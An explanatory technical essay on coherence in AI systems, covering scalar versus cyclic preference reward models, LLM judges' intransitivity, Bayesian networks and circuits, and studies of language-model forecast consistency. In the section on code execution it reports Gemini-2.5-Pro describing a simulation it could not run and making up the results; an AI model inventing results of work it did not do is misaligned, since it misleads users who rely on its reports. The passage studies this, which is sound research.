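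A scalar reward head guarantees antisymmetry and transitivity. It is a special case of the General Preference Model, because if b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to aᵢ − aⱼ, the difference between two scores. Both models need one run per response, so comparing ten responses takes ten runs. A network that takes two responses as input together needs 45 runs to compare every pair, or 90 to compare each pair in both orders.

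### The cost on cyclic data

Because of this guarantee, a scalar score cannot fully match preferences in the data that form a cycle. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the score can match at most two of the three comparisons, because any two of them imply the opposite of the third.

Training may not match even two of the three preferences in the cycle. With scores of 1, 0 and −1, the model correctly ranks A over B and B over C, but its confident error on C over A brings the total loss to 2.75. Three equal scores give a total loss of 2.08, the lowest possible for a balanced cycle. A Bradley-Terry model trained on that cycle alone would therefore learn to score all three equally.

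Zhang and colleagues tested this on cycles built from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for honesty, truthfulness, helpfulness and following instructions. They formed the cycles by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, which gave four datasets of 216 to 363 instances. The Bradley-Terry version, built on the small language model Gemma-2B, predicted 50.0 to 62.9 per cent of the preferences correctly. The General Preference Model predicted 100 per cent on all four datasets.

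A scalar score can reach at most 66.7 per cent accuracy on complete three-way cycles, so the Bradley-Terry model came fairly close to the limit on three of the datasets. The General Preference Model's perfect scores confirm that it can learn cycles, but they are little evidence of whether it can predict new ones, since Zhang and colleagues tested it on different pairs from the same datasets they had trained it on. They also created the cycles themselves, so the experiment doesn't measure how often people's preferences are cyclic.

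Results on ordinary preferences are closer. RewardBench tests whether a model ranks the better of two responses higher. After training on about 80,000 comparisons, the General Preference Model scored 82.29 against 74.85 for Bradley-Terry with the 2-billion-weight base, and 91.90 against 90.56 with an 8-billion-weight base. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) later retrained both kinds of model on similar data and found much smaller differences.

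| Test and base model | Bradley-Terry | General Preference Model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 2B, 2025 experiment | 74.85 | 82.29 | not tested |
| RewardBench, 8B, 2025 experiment | 90.56 | 91.90 | not tested |
| RewardBench, 2B, 2026 rerun | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| RewardBench, 8B, 2026 rerun | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2, 2B, 2026 | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| RewardBench 2, 8B, 2026 | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

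For each of the two more complex models, the reported score is the best among the list lengths tried, which slightly inflates it. The 7-point gap on the 2B base shrank to about 1 point in the rerun, mostly because the Bradley-Terry model scored higher. The gap nearly disappeared on RewardBench 2, a harder test that usually asks for the best of four responses.

Even the General Preference Model's remaining advantage may have nothing to do with cycles. Each RewardBench item is a single pair of responses, which can't contain a cycle, so a scalar score could in principle rank the pair correctly. The General Preference Model may be easier to train well because it represents each response with more than one number.

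Using the models to train a chatbot also gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds with preferences from the 2B models. Under one training method, the version trained with the General Preference Model beat GPT-4-Turbo's answers 45.61 per cent of the time, compared with 42.12 per cent for the version trained with Bradley-Terry scores. But its answers were longer, averaging 2,498 tokens against 2,136. Corrected for length, its win rate was 36.06 per cent, below the Bradley-Terry version's 40.01 per cent.

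### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The hybrid model in the table comes from Huang and colleagues, who add a scalar score to the General Preference Model's formula:

s(i over j) = r(i) − r(j) + (skew-symmetric product for i and j).

They base it on a theorem that any antisymmetric set of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Each response's score is its average log-odds against all the responses, including itself. The differences between these scores form the transitive part, and subtracting them from the log-odds leaves the cyclic part.

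For example, suppose the log-odds are 2 for A over B, 2 for B over C and 1 for A over C. The average for A is (0 + 2 + 1)/3 = 1, and the averages for B and C are 0 and −1. The differences between these scores give log-odds of 1, 1 and 2. The remainder is 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and −1 for A over C, which forms a cycle of equal strength. The original preferences consistently rank A above B above C, so preferences can have a cyclic part even when their ranking contains no cycle. The cyclic part makes the odds violate the multiplication rule.

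Huang and colleagues argue that the General Preference Model has trouble representing a cycle together with a response that beats every member of it. This is impossible with two numbers per response, because each response is then a point on a circle and beats only those less than 180° ahead of it, and the members of a cycle can't all fit into half a circle. With four numbers, it is possible. They also argue that for some cycles the model can't represent a dominant response at any fixed length, but their proof fixes the positions of the cycle's members in advance, so it doesn't rule out a different arrangement of the same cycle that would allow one. In their tests on constructed data with a cycle and a dominant response, the hybrid model identified the dominant response faster than a four-number General Preference Model and reached a higher final accuracy.

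The hybrid guarantees antisymmetry but only a weak form of transitivity. If the cyclic term is at most c, the higher-scoring response is always preferred when two scores differ by more than c. Cycles can then occur only among responses with fairly similar scores. A designer could choose c to set how much cyclic preference to allow, and c = 0 gives the Bradley-Terry model.

In practice, the two parts are not fully separate. The theory requires the numbers in the cyclic part to average zero over the responses, but in one trained model Huang and colleagues measured averages of 0.13 and −0.51. They concede that the cyclic part may have learned some of the ordinary ranking.

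### One judge, two ways of asking

Developers also use general language models as judges, without training a reward head. They can ask the judge to score each response separately (pointwise scoring) or to compare two responses directly. Pointwise scores guarantee a transitive ranking for the same reason rewards do, but direct comparisons don't.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares pointwise scoring with direct comparison on RewardBench. For pointwise scoring, the researchers averaged the scores 1 to 9, weighted by the probability the judge gave each. For direct comparison, they showed the judge both responses in each order and averaged the results. Pointwise scoring guarantees a transitive ranking, but GPT-4o chose the better response less often with it (88.0 per cent) than with direct comparison (90.5 per cent). The much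 smaller Llama-3.1-8B did better with pointwise scoring, at 79.3 against 74.2 per cent. The researchers suggest that only a capable judge can make use of seeing both responses. Both models date from 2024.

They also tried asking the judge to score two responses in one prompt. A response's score can then depend on which other response it is paired with, so the scores no longer guarantee transitive preferences.

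Even pointwise scoring can produce cycles if the developer compares whole distributions of scores. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give response A a score of 2, 4 or 9, response B a score of 1, 6 or 8, and response C a score of 3, 5 or 7. If we draw one score for each response, A beats B in 5 of the 9 combinations, B beats C in 5, and C beats A in 5. All three averages are 5, so comparing averages gives a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested a rule that prefers the response more likely to get the higher score, and it was about as accurate as comparing averages (87.8 against 88.0 per cent for GPT-4o). Comparing averages therefore rules out cycles without losing accuracy.

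A judge's scores and comparisons can also contradict each other. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found such conflicts in 23.32 per cent of pairs when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. The count includes pairs in which the judge gave both responses the same score on a five-point scale but picked a winner in the direct comparison. Using a finer scale and average scores reduced the figure to 14.89 per cent.

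The measured rate of intransitivity in direct comparisons depends on how one counts close calls. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from three language models at a time and averaged each judgment over both orders of the answers. GPT-4-Turbo's judgments were intransitive in 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of cases, most often when the three models were similarly good, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's in 21 to 23 per cent. This count treats a preference probability of 0.49 as a full reversal, so near-ties can appear as cycles.

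Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, instead recorded a tie whenever a judge changed its verdict after they swapped the texts. Their six judges, all small models, kept the same verdict in 22 to 84 per cent of pairs. Strict cycles made up 0.0 per cent of triples for every judge. Most of the violations, affecting 4 to 29 per cent of triples, were cases where the judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C.

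A single score can produce that pattern. If A, B and C score 2, 1.5 and 1 and the judge can't distinguish scores less than 0.6 apart, it will tie A with B and B with C but prefer A to C. Brocai and Becker argue that such close comparisons matter little for the final ranking. Across their tests, a judge's consistency on pairs far apart in quality correlated strongly (0.90) with how well its ranking matched the human one. The correlation for consistency on all pairs was weaker and not statistically significant.

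Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to a judge's comparisons afterwards also produces a transitive ranking. Xu and colleagues did this for 20 language models, comparing every model with every other. Their ranking had a 96.4 per cent correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, compared with 95.0 per cent for the usual method of testing every model against one fixed opponent.

### Are cycles errors or information?

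Whether transitivity is worth guaranteeing depends partly on why cycles appear in preference data. Some researchers treat them as mistakes. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) reports that removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, and concludes that most cycles are noise. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) argues that comparisons that appear in more cycles are more likely to be wrong, and uses this to clean AI judgments before training.

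Noise produces cycles. If three responses are equally good and each comparison is a coin flip, a cycle appears a quarter of the time. Even with scores of 2, 1 and 0, comparing each pair once under the Bradley-Terry model produces a cycle about 13 per cent of the time.

But a group's preferences can also form a cycle without anyone making a mistake. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when no pair is tied, a reward model can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle. Deleting one of the three comparisons as noise would discard a preference that two of the three people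 hold.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that a single person can also have cyclic preferences if different qualities decide different comparisons. It also cites a proof that pairwise comparisons of responses can't reveal what types of people are in a mixed group. Identifying them requires rankings of three or more responses. A more flexible preference model would therefore represent the group's cycle but still not show who disagrees with whom.

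The evidence for treating cycles as errors is weaker than it looks. *Voting with the Graph* assumes that a correct overall ranking exists, which is the point in dispute. Removing cycles improves benchmark results, but this shows only that the cleaned data are more useful for those tasks, many of which also assume a best answer. However, the best evidence that models gain from representing cycles comes from data that researchers constructed to contain them.

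Repeated comparisons could help settle the question. Hamilton and colleagues note that under the Bradley-Terry model, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as the reverse cycle. If A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, each cycle has a probability of 0.064. If many people compared the same three responses and one cycle appeared far more often than the other, Bradley-Terry noise couldn't explain the difference. Asking the same people again would then help distinguish disagreement within the group from cycles in one person's preferences.

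*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes human preferences as often intransitive but, as a practical compromise, uses a Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation. It corrects or gives less weight to comparisons whose cycles contradict a reward model aligned with human judgments. That is reasonable for a product that needs one ranking, but where a cycle reflects real disagreement, the correction resolves it even though nobody decided how it should be resolved.

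### Where the ordering stops

A single reward score guarantees transitive preferences only among responses to the same prompt, because the score r(y; x) depends on the prompt x as well as the response y. A reward model might score summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.9 after "Summarise this email", but at 0.8 and 1.0 after "Give me a summary of this email". The preference between A and B then reverses, although the ranking under each prompt is still transitive. With three wordings and three summaries, the preferences could form a cycle, with A scoring above B under one wording, B above C under another and C above A under the third.

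The training loss contains only differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt would leave the loss unchanged. A response that scores 3 on one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the policy, the language model trained on the rewards. Suppose someone asks the policy in separate sessions to choose between tea and coffee, coffee and juice, and juice and tea. Because these are three different prompts, the reward model could give the highest scores to "tea", "coffee" and "juice" respectively without a cycle in its ranking for any single prompt. A policy that maximised its reward perfectly would then choose in a cycle, taking tea over coffee, coffee over juice, and juice over tea.

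The policy also doesn't maximise reward alone. The standard training objective, as Zhang and colleagues write it, is the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model. At the exact optimum, the relative probability of two responses is

π(A)/π(B) = [π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β).

If β is 0.5 and A scores 1 point more than B, training multiplies the probability of A relative to B by about 7.4. But if the reference model was 20 times as likely to write B, the trained policy still writes B about 2.7 times as often as A. A policy can therefore give the lower-reward response more often.

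Comparisons between whole policies can be cyclic even when the rewards rank individual responses consistently. For example, suppose nine responses score 10, 20 and so on up to 90. Policy A writes the responses scoring 20, 40 and 90 equally often, policy B does the same with those scoring 10, 60 and 80, and policy C with those scoring 30, 50 and 70. The gaps are so large that the higher-scoring response almost always wins, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each about 5 times out of 9, as with the judge's scores earlier.

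A reward score also does not guarantee sensible choices between gambles. Suppose a reward model scores the text "you receive £100" at 2 and "you receive nothing" at 0. If those scores were utilities, a fair coin flip between the two results would have an expected utility of 1. But the model scores the coin flip from its description, and nothing in the network makes that score equal 1. It could be 2.5, which would rank the gamble above its best result, and the preferences among the three texts would still be transitive.

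Training on comparisons doesn't correct this automatically, because a Bradley-Terry score measures how reliably people choose one response over another. A 1-point lead means that people choose the higher-scoring response 73 per cent of the time, whether it is much better or only slightly but obviously better. Scores can predict these choices perfectly and still be the wrong numbers to average over uncertain results. To guarantee that scores work as expected utilities, a designer would have to compute them explicitly from the probabilities and utilities of the results.

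## What does an explicit probabilistic model guarantee, and what does it cost?

An explicit probabilistic model stores a joint distribution over named variables and calculates every answer from it. This makes the answers to separate questions agree, provided the questions concern those variables, whereas a softmax only makes the probabilities of the options within one answer sum to 1. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the number of possible outcomes doubles with each yes/no variable.

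### Five numbers and eight outcomes

A Bayesian network is a compact way to store a joint distribution. It consists of a diagram, with an arrow to each variable from the variables that directly influence it, and a table of probabilities for each variable given those influences. The arrows can't form a loop. Suppose storms cause both power cuts and late trains. The network then has two arrows, from "storm" to "power cut" and from "storm" to "late train", and needs five numbers:

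- a storm has probability 0.2
- a power cut has probability 0.3 in a storm and 0.05 otherwise
- the train is late with probability 0.6 in a storm and 0.1 otherwise.

Multiplying along the arrows gives the probability of each complete outcome. A storm with a power cut and a late train, for example, has probability 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036.

| | Power cut, late | Power cut, on time | No power cut, late | No power cut, on time |
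|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | 0.036 | 0.024 | 0.084 | 0.056 |
| No storm | 0.004 | 0.036 | 0.076 | 0.684 |

To find the probability that the train is late, the system adds the four entries with a late train and gets 0.20. For the probability that the train is not late, it adds the other four and gets 0.80. Each entry belongs to exactly one of the two sums, so the answers must add up to 1. For a conditional question, such as the probability of a storm given a late train, the system divides the probability of both (0.036 + 0.084 = 0.12) by the probability of a late train, which gives 0.60. Because a late train is evidence of a storm, it also raises the probability of a power cut from 0.10 to 0.20, although no arrow connects the train to the power cut.

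No set of these answers permits a Dutch book, because every bet at the system's prices has an average gain of zero under the eight probabilities, as with the weather numbers earlier. This includes bets on conditional probabilities, which return the stake if the condition fails. For example, someone who pays 0.60 for a ticket on a storm given a late train gains 0.40 with probability 0.12, loses 0.60 with probability 0.08, and otherwise gets the money back, so the average gain is 0.048 − 0.048 = 0.

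The model's probabilities are coherent even if the five numbers are inaccurate, as long as each lies between 0 and 1. The masked language models described earlier could contradict themselves because they predicted each of two words from the other, which a network without loops never does. The only gap in the guarantee is that a conditional probability is undefined if its condition has probability zero.

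### Why exact answers get expensive

A full probability table over n yes/no variables has 2ⁿ entries, so 30 variables need more than a billion. A Bayesian network needs at most 240 numbers for the same 30 variables if none has more than three direct influences. But answering a question by adding up the probabilities of outcomes would still take hundreds of millions of additions.

Variable elimination reduces the work by summing over one variable at a time. In the train example, the probabilities of a power cut and no power cut add to 1 whether or not there is a storm, so the system can ignore power cuts and calculate 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. In a chain of 30 variables where each influences only the next, the method needs about a hundred multiplications. But in a densely connected network, the intermediate tables can grow almost as large as the full table.

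No known method avoids this in every network, because exact inference is NP-hard. A logical formula can be turned into a Bayesian network by giving each of its variables a probability of 0.5 and adding variables that evaluate the formula step by step. The last added variable has a probability above zero of being true if and only if some combination of values makes the formula true. A polynomial-time method for exact inference in every Bayesian network would therefore solve the satisfiability problem in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

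Systems with large models often approximate probabilities rather than compute them exactly, which can make their answers incoherent. Suppose a system simulates 1,000 outcomes to answer "will the train be late?" and a fresh 1,000 to answer "will it be on time?". It might get 0.21 and 0.78, which add up to 0.99 and permit a Dutch book, although both simulations used the same network. Answering both questions from the same 1,000 outcomes prevents this. Those outcomes, weighted equally, form a probability distribution, so the answers can be slightly wrong but can't contradict each other.

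### Circuits that keep some questions cheap

Designers can also restrict the model so that exact answers stay fast. A probabilistic circuit is a calculation built from weighted sums and products, and the storm network can be written as one:

0.2 × s × (0.3p + 0.7p′) × (0.6t + 0.4t′) + 0.8 × s′ × (0.05p + 0.95p′) × (0.1t + 0.9t′).

The letter s is 1 if there is a storm and s′ is 1 if there is none, and the other two pairs of letters represent a power cut and a late train in the same way. Setting one letter in each pair to 1 and the other to 0 gives the probability of a single outcome. Setting both letters in a pair to 1 sums over that variable. With t = 1, t′ = 0 and every other letter at 1, the circuit computes the probability of a late train, 0.20, in a single pass. A conditional probability takes two passes and a division.

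*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2022) sets out the two properties that make this shortcut valid. The factors in each product must involve different variables (decomposability) so that the system can sum over each factor separately. The terms in each sum must involve the same variables (smoothness) because the shortcut would undercount any term that lacked one of them. Finding the most probable complete outcome efficiently also requires determinism, which means that at most one term in each sum is non-zero for any given outcome.

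Each pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, so the difficulty is finding a small circuit, and some distributions have none. According to Ahmed and colleagues, researchers have nevertheless trained circuits with hundreds of millions of parameters, and on several benchmarks these matched more flexible models that can't answer such questions exactly.

### Giving forbidden combinations zero probability

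A circuit can also serve as the last layer of a neural network, where it excludes combinations of labels that break a known rule. Suppose an image classifier treats its labels as independent and gives "cat" 0.6 and "animal" 0.5. It then assigns 0.30 to "cat but not animal", which is impossible. Ahmed and colleagues remove such combinations with the formula

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x),

where q is the network's distribution over label combinations y for input x, c is 1 for permitted combinations and 0 for forbidden ones, and Z rescales the result to sum to 1. In the example, the permitted combinations have a total probability of 0.70. Dividing by it gives 0.43 for "cat and animal", 0.29 for "animal but not cat" and 0.29 for neither. "Cat" now has a probability of 0.43 and "animal" 0.71. If both q and c are circuits with compatible structures, the layer can compute Z exactly.

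They tested the layer on maps from the game Warcraft II, divided into 12 × 12 tiles. The network had to mark the path with the lowest total weight from one corner to the opposite one. With an ordinary output layer, 56.9 per cent of its answers were valid paths and 55.0 per cent matched the correct path exactly. A penalty for invalid paths during training raised these figures to 61.2 and 59.4 per cent. With the new layer, every path was valid and 78.2 per cent were exactly right. The share of individual tiles marked correctly fell slightly, from 97.7 to 96.3 per cent, partly because a valid path that takes a different route gets many tiles wrong.

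A simpler layer is enough if the only rule is that some labels include others. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, set each class's probability to the highest value the network gives to the class or any of its subclasses. In the example, "animal" would rise to 0.6. They prove that no class can then be less probable than one of its subclasses, whatever the network outputs. The probabilities are therefore always coherent under the inclusion rule alone, because one can reproduce them by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and applying every label whose probability is at least that high. This procedure never applies "cat" without "animal". But the layer doesn't enforce other rules. If every picture shows at most one animal and the network gives "cat" and "dog" 0.5 each, "animal" should have a probability of 1, but the layer can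 leave it at 0.5.

This layer also needs a different training loss. Suppose a picture shows a dog, and the network gives "cat" 0.3 and "animal" 0.1. The layer raises "animal" to 0.3 to match "cat". The usual loss would then push "cat" up, because that also raises "animal". Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz changed the loss so that the value for "cat" counts toward "animal" only if the picture shows a cat. With both changes, their network scored best on 17 of 20 datasets, so the guarantee didn't reduce accuracy there.

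Exact layers become impractical as the rules get more complicated. In *CASPER*, Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) tested methods on their own version of the Warcraft task, allowing each method five seconds per training example. The layer from Ahmed and colleagues timed out even on 12 × 12 maps. Their method, CASPER, produced valid paths every time on 30 × 30 maps, although only 12.1 per cent were optimal. An unconstrained network produced valid paths 6.4 per cent of the time and the optimal path 5.1 per cent of the time.

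CASPER is faster partly because it guarantees less. It makes decisions one at a time, and if the most probable value would break a rule, it raises the probability of the most probable permitted value until that value ranks first. In an example from Konathala and colleagues, a shape must be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2. CASPER changes these to 0.405 for yellow and 0.395 and 0.2 for the others. Yellow is now the top choice, but the two impossible colours still have a total probability of 0.595, so the probabilities are incoherent with the rule. A designer who needs only a valid decision can accept this. Preparing the rules beforehand can also take exponential time if many variables constrain one another.

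### Programs written for one question

All these designs need someone to choose the variables in advance. A language model can choose them for each new situation by writing a probabilistic program, which is code that describes how to generate outcomes at random. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) built such a system with Llama-3.1-70B in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*.

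They tested it on short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, each followed by eight questions about the athletes and future matches. The language model first translates the story's observations and questions into code, then lists relevant background facts and how they depend on each other, and finally writes the full program. A tug-of-war program might give each athlete a fixed strength and a varying level of effort, and add up the pulls of each team's members. For a story in which an athlete had taken an energy drink, one program multiplied that athlete's pull by 1.3.

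The system then runs the program many times and discards every run that conflicts with the observations. This method, rejection sampling, becomes slow when the observations are improbable. In the storm example, a fifth of runs have a late train, so keeping 1,000 runs would require about 5,000 in total. Wong and colleagues kept 1,000 runs per question in two experiments but 500 in the third, which had more complex stories.

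The system's judgements matched people's better than those of the same language model answering directly or reasoning in words, especially in the third experiment, where participants had added unexpected details such as injuries. Wong and colleagues suggest that coherence may explain the better match, but they didn't isolate its effect. Matching human judgements also doesn't show that the answers are accurate. Some programs contained mistakes, such as leaving a pulled shoulder out of later matches, and running a faulty program gives coherent answers to the wrong problem. Wong and colleagues also expect newer reasoning models to do better both with and without a program.

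Later systems vary what the language model writes. *ANCHOR* (2026) has it write the structure and probabilities of a Bayesian network for each scenario, then computes exact answers by variable elimination. To ask fewer questions, it requests one probability per piece of evidence and subtracts that from 1 to get the probability without the evidence. If a train is late with probability 0.6 in a storm, this rule gives a probability of 0.4 when there is no storm, which is coherent but often wrong. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) treats ordinary Python code as the probabilistic program, so the language model doesn't need a specialised language.

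Running a program for every question takes time, so in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) used programs only to produce training data. They fine-tuned small language models on the answers the programs calculated, which reduced errors on new kinds of problem. But the fine-tuned models answer without running a program, so any coherence they have is learned.

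### What code execution changed

Filbry, Melo and Gal tested whether language models can carry out such calculations themselves in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (October 2026). In their main test, a model has to identify a fictional protein from the results of up to six experiments. The prompt states every probability distribution involved, so the correct answer follows from Bayes' rule. A formula gives that answer in the simple version of the test, but none exists for the hard version, where even the reference answer comes from simulation.

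Reasoning was enough to solve the simple version. In one example, the correct probabilities for the two remaining candidates were 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma-4-31B, an open-weight model, gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning and exactly the correct values with it.

In the hard version, Gemini-2.5-Pro set up the problem correctly and identified simulation as necessary. Without a tool to run a simulation, it described one and made up the results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it replaced uncertain quantities with their averages. With Python available, it wrote and ran a correct simulation. The table shows its answers for one example with four possible proteins.

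| Source of the answer | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 0.102 | 0.008 | 0.043 | 0.847 |
| Reasoning, told not to simulate | 0.546 | 0.454 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Reasoning and code | 0.372 | 0.214 | 0.148 | 0.266 |
| Reference | 0.360 | 0.216 | 0.162 | 0.261 |

All three of Gemini's answers sum to 1, so checking each answer separately for coherence would not have caught the invented one. Under Bayes' rule, no later evidence could raise the zero probabilities in the second answer. Filbry and colleagues attribute the small remaining difference between the code's answer and the reference to sampling noise. The program drew a million samples per protein, so most of that noise is probably in the reference.

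Code execution brought Gemini's average error across all 40 runs of the hard version close to zero, and Gemini chose experiments about as well as an ideal Bayesian agent. The test covered one language model from 2025, and the prompt supplied all the assumptions, so the result shows that a language model can calculate correctly from a given probabilistic model. Llama had the harder task of writing a good probabilistic model from a story.

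An explicit model outside the language model may also no longer improve results on some tasks. In a game of 20 questions about animals, Filbry and colleagues compared a program that tracked the remaining candidates with a reasoning model prompted to track them itself. The program had no consistent advantage, but only the program guarantees that the probabilities of the candidates it tracks sum to 1.

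### Two questions, two models

In the same study, researchers asked three language models for forecasts in 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules of probability. When related questions came in separate conversations, the answers broke the rule in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. For example, Gemini put the probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 at 35 per cent in one conversation, and the probability that it would not at 88 per cent in another. When all the related questions came in the same conversation, Gemini's answers broke a rule in 10 per cent of scenarios.

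These forecasts didn't use code, and code alone wouldn't guarantee agreement. A language model asked whether a train will be late might write a program about storms and get 0.20. If it were asked in another session whether the train will be on time, it might write a program about strikes and get 0.70. Each program is coherent, but the two answers sum to 0.90 rather than 1. In practice, the programs may often be similar. Wong and colleagues had Llama write ten programs for each story, and in two of their experiments the resulting judgements varied less than people's did. However, all ten programs came from the same story, and the prompts included example programs for similar sports.

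Filbry and colleagues recommend keeping an explicit record of the system's beliefs across conversations. If the system saves and reuses the storm network, its answers about storms, power cuts and late trains will all be consistent with each other. It can also add a consequence without changing the earlier answers. If the probability of missing a meeting is 0.5 when the train is late and 0.05 when it is on time, the overall probability of missing the meeting is 0.14, and the probability of a late train is still 0.20.

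Adding a cause is harder. Suppose the system learns nothing new about the world, but a later question mentions strikes, which have a probability of 0.1 and make every train late. If the other numbers stay the same, the probability of a late train rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.28. A bettor who bought a ticket from the system at 0.20 can now sell it back at 0.28 and keep 0.08, whether or not the train is late. The system could lower its other numbers to keep the probability at 0.20, but that would preserve a forecast it made without considering strikes.

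## How coherent are language models when nothing links their answers?

Most people who ask a language model for forecasts don't use a stored probability model to link the answers. Each session starts from scratch, so whether one answer is consistent with another depends on what the language model learned in training. Researchers measure this learned coherence by asking related questions in separate sessions and comparing the answers.

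### Fourteen questions about one stock

Andrews and Sarkar selected 100 pairs of a stock and a date from late 2025 and showed each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations. The next day's return could fall into one of four bands: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above. These bands combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "between −1 and 1". Each model gave each event's probability in a separate session, and the researchers calculated the largest profit per unit staked that a bettor could guarantee.

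The 15 models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.2 if a model's probabilities for an event and its opposite sum to 1.4, and 0.002 if they sum to 1.004. The earlier example, with probabilities of 0.4000, 0.3833 and 0.8167, allowed a profit of 0.011, about five times GPT-OSS-120B's average but far below Mistral's.

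Rounding can't explain even the smallest of these averages. The models' answers had four decimal places, and rounding at that level produces a profit of at most 0.00005. GPT-OSS-120B's answers allowed a profit of at least 0.001 in 48 of the 100 cases and at least 0.01 in six.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and all 15 models scored between 0.197 and 0.216. This is partly a matter of arithmetic. If an event has a true probability p and a model states q, the expected Brier score is

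p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

No forecaster can avoid the first term. If p is 0.5, that term is 0.25, and a forecast of 0.6 adds only 0.01. But a model that assigns 0.6 to both the event and its opposite gives a bettor a guaranteed profit of 0.1 per unit staked. Coherence can therefore separate models that look almost equally accurate. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed reliably in coherence and only 32 in accuracy. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

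Incoherence rose when questions linked two stocks or two days. In one test, GPT-OSS-120B gave eight probabilities for stocks A and B. Four were for A landing in each of its bands. The other four were for A landing in one particular band while B landed in each of its four bands, so they had to sum to the probability given for that band of A. In the comparison set, each joint question used a different band for A, so the answers didn't have to satisfy this equation. The linked questions raised the bettor's profit by about 0.001, and similar questions about two days raised it by 0.002. Part of this increase would occur even if the individual answers were equally good, because an extra equation gives the bettor another way to profit from the same errors.

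### Irrelevant remarks and joint questions

Small changes to the prompt also affected coherence. Andrews and Sarkar tested seven short notes from the person requesting the forecast, adding one at a time. For example, the person said that they had drunk coffee that morning, that their phone battery was at 70 per cent, or that they felt fearful or optimistic about the stock. Most of the notes significantly raised GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from the optimistic note and from one in which the person admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 per cent.

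Such notes can cause incoherence by pulling every answer towards the same number. Suppose a model would give an event a probability of 0.30 and its opposite 0.70, and a note moves each answer a fifth of the way towards 0.70. The answers become 0.38 and 0.70, which sum to 1.08. Real information about the stock would raise one probability and lower the other by the same amount.

Relevant information didn't reliably help either. Coherence improved when the prompt included how often past returns had fallen in each band, but worsened when the prompt instructed the model to count those frequencies itself and adjust them using its judgement. Naming the company reduced coherence slightly, and adding a news headline reduced it much more.

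Averaging several answers to the same question improved coherence only modestly, because 95 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions. Its incoherence was therefore mostly stable rather than random.

Asking all 14 questions in one prompt reduced the profit almost to the level rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its opposite together also helped, but pairing less closely related events made coherence worse. The model could evidently make its answers consistent when all the questions were in the same prompt. But asking questions together doesn't guarantee coherence, because Gemini's forecasts, described earlier, sometimes broke the rules even within one conversation. It also can't help when another user asks a related question a week later.

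### Two routes to the same probability

A model can estimate the probability of an event directly, or consider the possible circumstances one by one and combine the results. The law of total probability requires both routes to give the same answer:

P(X) = Σ P(z) × P(X | z),

where the sum runs over every possible state z of some unknown circumstance. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether seven recent models follow this rule when they have to infer z from evidence.

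In one test item, three news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless. The prompt gives the sources' track records and the accuracy of each kind of source, but not which sources are careful. The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.307. One source, the Gazette, is careful with probability 0.258. The plant will close with probability 0.114 if the Gazette is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. Combining these gives 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307, the same as the direct answer.

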